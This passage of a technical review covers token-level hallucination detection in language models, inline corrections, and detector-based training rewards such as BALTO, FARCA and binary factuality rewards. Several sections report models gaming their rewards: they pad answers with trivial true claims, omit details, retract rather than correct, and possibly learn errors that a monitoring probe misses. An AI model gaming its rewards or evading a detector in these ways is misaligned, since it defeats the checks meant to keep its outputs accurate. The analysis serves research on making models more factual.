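The classifier uses three measures of confidence and two numbers from each attention head: the share of attention on the image and the share on the first token of the input. Heads often attend to the first token when they have nothing relevant to attend to. When LLaVA-1.5-7B named an object that wasn't in the image, 455 of its 1,024 heads attended more to the first token and 569 attended less. These changes cancel out when averaged across heads, so average attention to the first token had an AUC of only 0.50. The classifier,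 which weights each head separately, reached 0.935.

Yang and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier would accept 90% of the real objects in a separate set of captions. On AMBER, a test of image descriptions, this reduced the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image from 7.8% to 4.4%. The captions still mentioned 50.8% of the objects they should have, compared with 51.0% before. A lower threshold reduced the share of false objects to 2.8%, but the captions mentioned only 38.2% of the real ones. With another model, Qwen2-VL, the 90% setting reduced coverage of real objects from 68.4% to 55.6%.

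The method took 1.61 times as long as ordinary decoding. This slowdown is modest for a method that rewrites text, because most captions need no rewriting. In a test on 4,500 other images, the program went back at least once in only 15% of captions. The benefit was smaller in that test: the share of captions that mentioned an object known to be absent fell from 8.9% to 7.9%.

Banning a word suits image descriptions because the model can usually mention something else in the picture, but a sentence about a person's birth may need a particular year. Suppose a model gives a wrong year a probability of 0.4, the right year 0.1, and other wrong years 0.5 in total. If the program bans that first wrong year, the probability of the right one rises only to 0.1 / 0.6, or 17%. Five times out of six, the model would replace one false year with another, unless the program went back far enough for the model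 to leave the year out.

### Why a late correction may fail

How far back a program must go to correct an error depends on when the model became likely to make it. To study this, Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, sampled 20 completions for each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. For 27 of the prompts, at least two completions were correct and at least two were hallucinated. Since the prompt was the same each time, only the random choice of tokens could have caused the difference.

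In 23 of the 25 prompts analyzed, the model's predictions in correct and hallucinated runs clearly diverged right after the first generated token. A detector that fires only when a false name appears would therefore often fire after the hallucinated run had already diverged from the correct ones.

Akarlar then replaced the hidden state at one layer and one token of a hallucinated run with the state from a correct run of the same prompt. At the best layer, this corrected 33% of the runs, compared with 10% when the model answered the prompt again. The reverse replacement spoiled up to 87.5% of correct runs. The correction rate also fell from 29% at the first step after the divergence to 12.5% two steps later. Akarlar concludes that hallucinations start easily and are hard to correct.

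The evidence for this asymmetry is weak. Each rate is based on 24 trials, so the 95% confidence interval for the 33% rate runs from 18% to 53%. Fresh answers to these prompts were correct only 10% of the time, so a disturbed correct run may just fall back to what the model usually writes. Testing this would require putting unrelated hidden states into correct runs. Akarlar also reports that correction needs changes at several steps, because the success rate at one layer rose from 12.5% with one step to 33% with four. But in another experiment in the study, changing the same layer at the same single step succeeded 29% of the time.

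Replacing a hidden state also differs from deleting text. In Akarlar's experiment, the tokens before the change keep influencing the model, whereas deleting tokens and restoring the stored computations returns the model exactly to its earlier state. The results therefore don't show that going back is futile, but they are a reason to go back further than the flagged word. If a program deletes only the year from a sentence that begins "She won the award in", the model still has to supply a year.

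### Correcting the answer in the text

Prasad and colleagues leave the error in place and insert a correction after it. Their monitor uses two probes on Gemma's hidden states. The localization probe, a small four-layer network, predicts whether each token belongs to the same entity as the token before it. This divides the text into entities without an annotator. The classification probe then reads the hidden states of all the tokens in an entity and estimates the probability that the entity is false. It uses more information than a probe that scores each token separately, but it can't flag an error until the entity is complete.

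The program takes the first entity with a probability of at least 0.7 and asks the model about it in a separate prompt, which describes the text as a student's answer in which a grader has flagged a possible error. The model can maintain the statement, correct it, or retract it if it can't give the right answer, and it writes a short passage for its choice. In the main setting, the model does this 32 times. The program picks the most common choice, then the passage for that choice that another probe rates highest. The program inserts a retraction or correction after the flagged entity, the model continues from there, and the monitor checks for the next error.

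Prasad and colleagues also trained the model to write better corrections. They report that the whole system reduces hallucinations by 58%. The table breaks down this reduction, using averages over three runs.

| Setting | False entities per answer | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10 |
| Trained model, corrections inserted | 9.6 | 35 |
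| The same, after counting repairs and damage | 7.4 | 13 |

For the last row, the researchers subtracted the errors that the insertions repaired (about 3.1 per answer) and added the true details that the insertions damaged (about 0.9). The false words of a repaired error are still in the answer, followed by a correction or retraction, so someone who skips the insertions would find 9.6 false entities, a reduction of 45%.

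#### Which errors the system repairs

With insertions, the monitor had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.56, so it missed 44% of the false entities. Of those the monitor caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and left 42% unrepaired. Overall, the model corrected or retracted only about a third of the false entities.

Detecting a false detail doesn't give a model the correct one. Before training, Gemma gave a correct replacement in 15% of its attempts to correct an entity known to be false. In 73% of attempts it missed the error, for example by changing a different part of the sentence. Retractions were easier, and 69% of them withdrew the false detail.

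The option to maintain a statement should protect true details from false alarms. But in the runs with 32 samples, the trained model never maintained a true detail that the detector had flagged. The original model, which answered only once, maintained about 38% of such details. It also maintained 39% of the false entities in the training data, so its choice apparently had little to do with whether a detail was true. Training did not reward maintaining a statement, and the trained model almost always follows the detector.

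This makes the monitor's precision very important. If the model repairs 58% of the errors that the monitor correctly flags and damages every true detail that it wrongly flags, repairs outnumber damage only when

0.58 · precision > 1 − precision

or when precision is above 63%. The monitor's 85% is well above this, but precision falls when a model makes fewer errors. In these experiments, the monitor wrongly flagged about 1.8% of the entities that weren't false. Suppose the same monitor checked an answer with 63 entities, of which only two were false. It would catch about 1.1 of the false ones, leading to 0.6 repairs, and it would also flag 1.1 true ones. The insertions would then damage more details than they repaired, so a more accurate model would need a higher threshold.

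The measurements also depend on Gemini, which labelled the probes' training data and judged the final answers with the same prompts and search tools, although Prasad and colleagues also checked its verdicts by hand. If Gemini wrongly rejects a true but obscure detail and the model retracts it, the retraction counts as a success.

#### When repeated corrections break the answer

The insertions can also make an answer harder to read. They averaged about 180 tokens during training, so the six or so in a typical answer would add over 1,000 tokens. In a blind comparison, Gemini rated the trained model's answers above the original model's 50.9% of the time. None of those answers contained insertions, so the comparison doesn't show whether readers would accept repeated interruptions.

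In about 3% of answers, the insertions led to a breakdown. One prompt asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case. The model first corrected its statement that the case involved a raid on a logging operation. Later, it incorrectly wrote that it didn't know the case. From then on, it kept describing the case and immediately retracting what it had written.

According to Prasad and colleagues, this happens when an incorrect insertion near the beginning contradicts the premise of the question. In an earlier version, the probe sometimes fired again right after an insertion, causing a loop of corrections. Adding line breaks around the inserted text fixed this. The researchers expect that a more capable model, trained on answers with insertions, would avoid the remaining breakdowns.

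### Finding errors or making the model more cautious

The largest part of the 58% reduction, 35 points, comes from the model writing fewer false entities in answers that contain corrections, which leaves the monitor fewer errors to locate. Prasad and colleagues suggest that the insertions make the model more cautious as it continues.

Their results with the untrained model support this. Its insertions repaired only about 21% of the errors that the monitor caught, but they still made the rest of the answer more accurate and reduced the number of false entities per answer by 26%, from 17.5 to 13.0.

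The trained model's greater caution doesn't seem to come simply from writing less. Its answers with insertions contained 59.1 entities on average, compared with 63.6 in the original model's answers, but the number that Gemini did not mark as false rose from about 46 to 49.5. Some of these entities may come from the inserted passages, which can repeat details or add new ones. The model may also have switched to safer or vaguer details, such as a decade instead of a year, which an entity count wouldn't show.

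Two studies of image descriptions provide better evidence that location matters. Yang and colleagues changed only the features that triggered the rollback method. They again set each threshold to accept 90% of real objects.

| Trigger | AUC | False objects | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rollback | – | 7.8% | 51.0% |
| Model's confidence | 0.70 | 8.5% | 51.3% |
| With attention to the first token added | 0.89 | 6.3% | 47.7% |
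| With attention to the image added | 0.89 | 4.7% | 47.0% |
| Same features, classifier with fewer weights | 0.94 | 4.4% | 50.8% |

Rolling back whenever the model lacked confidence made the captions slightly worse, so interrupting the model isn't enough. The last two rows use the same features and nearly the same rollback procedure, but the better classifier preserved more of the real objects. A competing method, OWL, also reached 4.4% false objects, but it did so by describing less of the image, mentioning only 34.9% of the real objects.

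Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HALMES*, tested the effect of timing directly. They used contrastive decoding, which computes the scores for the next token twice, usually once with the normal input and once with a distorted version. It then combines them as

(1 + α) · normal score − α · distorted score

where α sets the strength of the correction. This penalizes words that the model would write even without a clear view of the image. Most versions make the correction at every token, which can spoil captions that would have been right. Hu and colleagues instead trained a detector to recognize risky passages from the attention over the last few tokens, and applied the correction only there.

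The detector triggered the correction at about 70% of tokens, so Hu and colleagues compared it with correcting a random 70% of tokens and with a fixed cycle of correcting seven tokens and skipping three. The table gives averages over five versions of contrastive decoding on 100 images.

| When the correction applies | False objects among those mentioned | Captions with a false object | Real objects mentioned |
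|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.5% | 37.0% | 38.8% |
| Always | 13.1% | 36.4% | 40.7% |
| Random 70% | 14.6% | 36.9% | 40.8% |
| Fixed cycle, 70% | 14.7% | 36.5% | 41.0% |
| When the detector fires | 12.3% | 32.4% | 44.8% |

Corrections triggered by the detector worked better on all three measures than equally frequent corrections made at random times. This is good evidence that timing matters, although 100 images is a small sample. A detector that fires at 70% of tokens mostly identifies the passages that the program should leave alone, rather than pinpointing errors.

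The image studies are compatible with the results on long answers, because the methods differ in what they leave in the text. A rollback or contrastive correction leaves no sign of the problem in the caption, so the model has no example of caution to follow. The insertions of Prasad and colleagues stay in the text and can influence everything the model writes next. In the TokenHD experiment, where a model revised finished mathematical solutions, marking the suspicious spans helped only slightly more than telling the model that the solution was wrong.

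An experiment could measure how much the detector contributes in long answers by giving the same model the same prompts under four conditions: no insertions, corrections where the detector fires, the same number of corrections at randomly chosen entities, and a single warning about accuracy at the start. People would then count the true and false details outside the inserted passages and note how specific they are. If random corrections or the opening warning prevented as many new errors as the detector-triggered corrections, the detector's own contribution would be closer to the 13 points from direct repairs than to the full 58.

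## Using token-level detector scores to train more factual models

Correcting an answer as the model writes it requires running a detector every time. Training the model with the detector's scores as rewards could make this unnecessary, because the model may learn to invent fewer details.

### What one reward does to a long answer

A common way to train a model on long answers is the kind of reinforcement learning that Su and colleagues used for their reasoning detector. The model makes several attempts at each prompt, and each attempt gets an advantage A, the distance of its reward from the average in standard deviations. The algorithm then changes the model's weights in the direction

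Σₜ A · ∇ log P(yₜ | prompt and earlier tokens), summed over all tokens in the answer

Moving the weights along the gradient ∇ log P makes token yₜ more likely. A positive advantage therefore raises the probability of every token of the answer in its context, and a negative advantage lowers it.

Take the invented bridge sentence again, in which only the designer is wrong. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at it, five with an error (reward 0) and three without (reward 1). The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48, so every token in a faulty attempt has an advantage of −0.77. A token-level reward would change the update like this:

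| Tokens in a faulty attempt | One reward for the answer | Token-level penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Larkfield Bridge", "1931" | −0.77 | 0 |
| "opened in", "to a design by" | −0.77 | 0 |
| "Ingrid Dahl" | −0.77 | −1 |

The undeserved penalties partly cancel out. Tokens in the three correct attempts have an advantage of +1.29, so if "1931" appears in all eight attempts, its advantages add up to 5 · (−0.77) + 3 · 1.29, or about 0. Training with a single reward can eventually identify the faulty name, but the signal is very noisy. It fails completely when every attempt contains an error, because all rewards are then equal and all advantages are zero. It also penalizes true details that appear mainly in longer answers, which have more chances to go wrong, so the model learns to say less.

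Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, measured how often Qwen3-8B hallucinates when it answers financial questions from supplied documents. On average, 2.8% of an answer's tokens were hallucinated, but 95% of the groups of eight attempts included at least one faulty answer.

In an earlier paper, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues used human annotations to train separate reward models for different kinds of error, including factual ones. They then gave rewards after each segment of an answer. A token-level detector could supply such dense rewards automatically. Min, Pang and colleagues suggest this use for TokenHD, but they haven't trained a model this way.

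### BALTO: balancing penalties and rewards

BALTO, the training method of Li, Guo and colleagues, gets its token labels from a separate language model that reads the answer and its source document. The labels therefore concern grounded hallucinations. For each of the eight attempts, the method works as follows:

1. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B extracts the checkable claims and compares each one with the document.
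2. For a false claim, it also copies out the smallest wrong piece. In "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", this might be only "11.4%".
3. A program finds these pieces in the answer and labels their tokens as hallucinated. If the error can't be isolated, the whole claim gets this label.
4. Tokens in supported claims count as faithful. All other tokens are neutral, including the correct parts of false claims.

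If an answer has N⁻ hallucinated and N⁺ faithful tokens, the advantages are

- −1 for a hallucinated token
- N⁻ / N⁺ for a faithful token
- 0 for a neutral token

In the bridge sentence, the designer's name has four tokens, and the bridge's name and the year together have five. Each of those five tokens gets a reward of 4/5, or 0.8, so the rewards and penalties add up to zero.

This balance discourages the model from both withholding facts and padding its answers. With penalties alone, the model can avoid penalties by stating fewer facts. With a fixed reward of 1 for each faithful token, an answer with 5 hallucinated and 200 faithful tokens would total +195, and adding safe facts would raise the total further. BALTO instead divides a total reward of 5 among that answer's faithful tokens, regardless of how many there are. An answer without errors gets no reward or penalty, so the model gains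 nothing by making it longer.

The balance works best when errors are rare. In an answer with ten hallucinated tokens and one faithful token, the faithful one would get an advantage of 10. Li, Guo and colleagues say the advantages stay between −1 and 1, but this is true only if hallucinated tokens don't outnumber faithful ones.

They also prove, under simplifying assumptions about how token gradients are correlated, that BALTO's updates are less noisy than those from a single reward if

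N⁻ < √T / 2

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. At the average hallucination rate of 2.8%, this guarantee holds for answers of up to about 325 tokens. Longer answers may still benefit, but the proof no longer covers them.

#### Results

The table shows Qwen3-8B after training with different rewards. "Error-free" is the share of answers without a hallucinated claim, and "as detailed" is the share with at least as many claims as the untrained model's answer. FSPO, an earlier token-level method, starts from a whole-answer advantage and reverses its sign for correct claims when it is negative and for hallucinated claims when it is positive.

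| Training reward | RAGTruth, error-free | RAGTruth, as detailed | Finance, error-free | Finance, as detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.4% | – | 34.6% | – |
| 1 if the whole answer is correct, else 0 | 89.8% | 55.6% | 90.2% | 39.1% |
| Share of claims that are correct | 92.0% | 73.8% | 91.7% | 51.1% |
| FSPO | 73.1% | 84.9% | 59.4% | 82.0% |
| BALTO | 98.4% | 71.1% | 92.5% | 57.9% |

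BALTO beats the all-or-nothing reward on every measure here. Its lead is smaller over a reward based on the share of correct claims, which also gives each answer a single reward. Compared with that baseline, BALTO produces fewer faulty answers on RAGTruth but slightly less detail. On the financial questions, it keeps more detail at nearly the same rate of faulty answers, though 42% of its financial answers contain fewer claims than before training.

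Li, Guo and colleagues multiply the two percentages to get a combined score. On Qwen3-4B, BALTO has the highest score of the training methods, but the untrained model scores higher on two of the three benchmarks, with 62.2 against 53.3 on RAGTruth and 57.1 against 37.3 on the financial questions. The score is strict, since it treats an answer with one claim fewer as a complete failure of detail, but it doesn't support the view that training had no downside for the smaller model.

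The model that supplied the training labels also graded these answers, so its biases may have inflated the gains. Two other checks avoid this problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 compared pairs of answers, and those produced after training with the all-or-nothing reward won 45% and 44% of comparisons with BALTO's on the two datasets. On ConFiQA, whose documents deliberately contradict well-known facts, a program matched answers against a key, and BALTO raised accuracy from 70.6% to 80.2%. An answer counts as accurate there if it follows the document, even when the document is wrong, which is also what a grounded detector rewards.

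#### What happens when the labels are wrong

Li, Guo and colleagues tested variations of the method on the financial questions:

| Version | Error-free | As detailed |
|---|---|---|
| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% |
| No reward for faithful tokens | 78.2% | 36.1% |
| Fixed reward of 1 for each faithful token | 49.6% | 77.4% |
| Penalty for the entire false claim | 82.4% | 46.8% |
| 20% of hallucinated tokens missed | 87.5% | 55.7% |
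| 20% of faithful tokens labelled hallucinated | 76.5% | 43.4% |

Both parts of the balance matter, and so does penalizing only the incorrect words. Penalizing the whole claim makes answers less accurate and less detailed, probably because the model also learns to avoid the correct words around an error.

The last two rows suggest that false alarms do more damage than missed errors, but the comparison is uneven. In an answer with 5 hallucinated and 95 faithful tokens, missing 20% of the hallucinated tokens changes one label, while mislabelling 20% of the faithful tokens changes 19. The label errors in these tests were also random. A detector that consistently rejects obscure true facts could teach the model to stop mentioning them, and the table doesn't cover that case.

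BALTO's labels contain mistakes too. When people checked 90 answers, they agreed with the grader on 81% of the claims it had labeled hallucinated. In the claims it had rightly rejected, 95% of the tokens it marked were part of the error. In the earlier 63-entity example, only about 70% of the entities that a streaming probe flagged were false. Nobody has trained a model with BALTO's rule and a probe's labels, so it is unknown whether the probe's labels are accurate enough.

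### FARCA: matching rewards to the text that earned them

Some training methods check written reasoning one step at a time and give every token in a step the same signal, even if the step contains both a true and a false fact. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by having GPT-4o split the reasoning into single facts and report which words each fact came from. Rules correct the matches where a name appears twice or a pronoun has been replaced. The program found the source text for about 98% of the facts and discarded the rest.

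A smaller model then compares each fact with the supplied evidence and gives it a score r from −1 (unsupported) to 1 (supported). To estimate how far to trust this score, the program removes the evidence sentence most similar to the fact and checks again. If the score changes by Δ, its weight is

w = σ((Δ − 0.16) / 0.2)

The advantage for the fact's tokens combines the advantage A of the whole attempt with the factual score:

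A′ = (1 − w) · A + w · r · |A|

Suppose an attempt ends in a wrong answer and has an advantage of −0.8, but one fact in it has a score of 0.9. If removing the key sentence changes that score by 1.2, the weight is 0.99 and the fact's tokens get +0.71. If it changes the score by only 0.05, the weight is 0.37 and the tokens get −0.24. The second weight is lower because such a small change is treated as a sign that the checking model didn't really rely on the evidence.

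This rule has a weakness with invented facts that the evidence never mentions. Removing a sentence from the evidence hardly changes their score, because no sentence was relevant to them. Suppose such a fact has a score of −0.9, which changes by 0.02 when a sentence is removed, in an attempt with a correct final answer and an advantage of 0.8. The weight is 0.33, and the invented fact's tokens still get a reward of 0.30.

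Xie and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models with FARCA. On Qwen2.5-3B, it averaged 25.4 over four hallucination benchmarks, compared with 23.6 for the best competing factual method and 23.2 for training on final answers and format alone. Spreading the factual signal over the whole sentence lowered the average to 24.4, so exact location helped by only about a point. Trusting every score fully also lowered the average to 24.4. FARCA scored ten points higher than ordinary training on a set of mathematics problems that had no factual rewards, so something other than better factual credit may have contributed to its results. The benchmarks use short answers, and the method rewards the reasoning before them, so its effect on a long biography is unknown.

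### Rewarding repairs with probes

BALTO and FARCA use a language model to check the facts in every attempt. Prasad and colleagues instead use probes on hidden states to train their system, whose inline corrections and retractions reduced hallucinations by 58%. They reward the repairs but not the tokens of the original answer.

At each training step, Gemma 3 12B writes 512 answers. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes them, and the monitoring probes flag possible errors. For each of 1,024 flagged entities, the model being trained writes 32 repairs, and two further probes on the frozen copy score them. The correction probe estimates the probability that a correction fixed the error without adding another, and the retraction probe estimates the probability that a retraction withdrew the right detail. Both were trained on repairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro graded using web search.

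A probe that checks only for good repairs may accept unreadable ones, so the original Gemma also judges each repair. An illegible repair gets −0.2, and one that is vague or mentions "the student" from the prompt gets 0. Retracting a detail is easier than correcting it, so Prasad and colleagues capped the reward for retractions at about 0.62, compared with 0.95 for corrections. They also lowered it whenever retractions exceeded 40% of the repairs.

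The model still learned to retract first, which was the easier option. After 60 of the 360 training steps, it retracted 50% of the false entities that the monitor caught, up from 13%, while the share it successfully corrected fell from 4% to 3%. By the end of training, it corrected 17% and retracted 36%, with one attempt per entity.

#### Fewer errors without a monitor

After training, the model's ordinary answers also had 10% fewer false entities, even with no monitor running. This was a side benefit, since no reward depended directly on whether the original answer was true. The number of false entities hadn't changed after 60 steps, but most of the decline had happened by step 300.

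The training method seems to matter. When Prasad and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma to imitate the repairs in the probes' training data, false entities in ordinary answers didn't decrease, though they evaluated only one such run. In an earlier version of the project, they used Gemma's own written grades as the reward, and the model hallucinated more.

The trained model's answers contained 63.4 entities on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so the model probably didn't lower its error count by saying less. But the total doesn't show what replaced the false entities. Gemini has a separate label for details it can't verify, so the model may have replaced some false details with unverifiable ones.

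Other abilities changed little. Accuracy on MMLU, the test of exam questions, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Scores on nine other benchmarks covering mathematics, science and common sense changed by at most one point.

#### What the rewards cost

Each step required 32,768 rewards, or about 9.8 million over the first 300 steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini assign them would have cost $344,064, at $35 per thousand web searches and one search per repair. Computing the rewards with probes took 12.4 hours on 128 GPUs and cost $3,818, about one-ninetieth as much.

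The estimate for Gemini excludes the cost of running the model, which makes it low. But the figure for the probes excludes their training labels. Gemini graded about 659,000 repairs to produce those labels, which would cost another $23,000 at one search each. With the labels included, the first training run cost about one-thirteenth as much as using Gemini throughout, and later runs could reuse the probes.

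Learning the reward in advance avoids searches during training, and it doesn't require token-level scores. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, also take this approach but give each answer a single reward. Before training, they sample eight answers per question from the original model and check the claims against Wikipedia. The confirmed facts become a checklist, and a small model learns from the checked claims to estimate whether a new one is true. The reward depends partly on how many checklist facts an answer includes, so the model being trained can't score well just by avoiding claims.

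### The case for one strict score

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, argue for a coarser reward. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is 0 if anything in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 1 otherwise. Before training, a program collects up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, the program selects the most relevant passages, and Qwen3-32B compares them with the entire answer in one pass, without dividing the answer into claims.

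They mainly argue that partial credit is easy to game. If four of an answer's eight claims are true, the share of true claims is 0.5. Adding eight trivial but true statements raises the share to 0.75 without fixing any errors, while the binary reward stays at 0. Chen and colleagues found that models trained on the share of supported claims did drift towards general statements or irrelevant facts.

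The table compares both rewards on Qwen3-8B. The last column shows how a language-model judge rated the answers to ordinary user requests on AlpacaEval.

| Training reward | False claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Most of the claims the model left out were false, even though the reward didn't identify which claims were false.

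For short questions, training rewards "I don't know" as much as a correct answer. On PopQA, a set of questions often about obscure subjects, the trained model declined to answer 55% of the time. It gave 62% fewer wrong answers and about 12% fewer correct ones. On SimpleQA, using a probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B avoided 83% of wrong answers but lost 55% of the correct ones. The models and questions differ, but training may be a way to make a model abstain while losing fewer correct answers.

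#### How a strict score can be gamed

A binary reward still favors short answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, an answer with one claim is error-free 90% of the time, and an answer with ten claims is error-free 35% of the time. Chen and colleagues limit this effect by penalizing departures from the original model. When they made the penalty too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers. They also stopped training if any general benchmark score fell by more than 10%, which partly explains why those scores stayed stable.

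Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, had less success with a similar reward. Their reward is 1 only if no sentence in the answer is unsupported or contradicted. On Qwen3-4B, training with this reward raised the share of fully grounded answers from 21% to 41%, but the average number of factual sentences fell from 16.0 to 11.7. Coverage, measured against a checklist of what each answer should contain, also fell, from 0.46 to 0.33. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, coverage fell by more than half.

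The two rewards treat missing evidence differently. Chen and colleagues penalize only contradictions, so the model isn't penalized for inventing a detail that no retrieved page mentions. Wang, Yang and colleagues also penalize unsupported sentences, which creates a stronger incentive to omit information. They got a better balance by basing 50% of the reward on grounding, 40% on covering the checklist and 10% on being preferred to the original model's answer. This raised both grounding and coverage above the original model's levels, although only 27% of answers were fully grounded.

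### Comparing token-level and whole-answer rewards

| | BALTO | Repair probes | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives the reward | Tokens in factual claims | Each repair | The whole answer |
| What checks the facts | A language model with a source document | Probes on a frozen copy | A language model with stored web pages |
| Detail after training | 71% of RAGTruth answers and 58% of financial ones at least as detailed | 63.4 entities per answer, 63.6 before | 13.6 claims per biography, 30.0 before, with almost as many correct ones |

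The most direct evidence for token-level rewards is that BALTO outperformed the all-or-nothing reward, because both used the same models, questions and grader. But that all-or-nothing reward also penalized unsupported claims, so it is closer to the one Wang, Yang and colleagues tested. No experiment has compared BALTO with the more lenient reward of Chen and colleagues, which preserved correct details better.

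The argument about gaming doesn't settle the choice either, because it applies to rewards that add up credit for true statements. BALTO's fixed-reward variant failed as Chen and colleagues would expect, giving more detail but making errors in half of its answers. The balanced version removes most of the incentive to pad, and the binary reward removes all of it.

Having BALTO's grader mark the wrong words as well as the false claims made checking 3% slower and each training step about 1% slower. Chen and colleagues report that checking the whole answer at once is two to four times faster than extracting and verifying its claims, but their method, like BALTO, needs a large language model throughout training. The repair probes avoid most of that computation, though they haven't been used to reward the tokens of an original answer.

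### Does training against a detector ruin it?

A model trained to satisfy a detector may learn to write errors that the detector misses instead of making fewer errors.

Prasad and colleagues offer a partial safeguard by running the reward probes on the frozen copy. Training changes the new model's hidden states, but the probes don't read those states, so the new model can affect its reward only through the text it writes. A text could still earn an undeserved score, but the judges for legibility and relevance and the penalty for moving away from the original model make this harder.

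New labels can show whether the reward still tracks real improvement. Gemini graded the trained model's new repairs using web search, and the share of caught errors that the model corrected or retracted had risen from 17% to 52%. The model evidently learned more than how to get good scores from the probes. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so Gemini may make some of the same mistakes.

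The monitoring probes also worked almost as well after training. They detected 62% of the false entities in the original model's answers and 61% in the trained model's, even though in the second case they read the trained model's own hidden states. This is little evidence about the effects of training against a detector, because the model lost no reward when the monitor flagged something.

Prasad and colleagues used the reward probes, which training had optimized against, to select the best of 32 repairs. They applied the probes to the hidden states of either the frozen copy or the trained model. Either way, about 55% of the caught errors were repaired, so the change in hidden states did no visible harm.

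A less reassuring result in their data is that using the probes to choose among 32 repairs helped much less after training. It raised the share of errors repaired from 17% to 31% before training, but only from 52% to 55% afterward. The repairs may have become so similar in quality that there was little left to choose between, or the probes may have become worse at distinguishing good repairs from bad ones. Measuring the probes' AUC on fresh labels before and after training would show which explanation is right, but no such figures are available.

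These results cover only 360 training steps on one model, and Prasad and colleagues consider it plausible that further training would weaken the safeguard. The evidence for BALTO is weaker because its grader, which stayed frozen during training, also produced the main results. An error the grader failed to detect in training would therefore also be missing from the final count.
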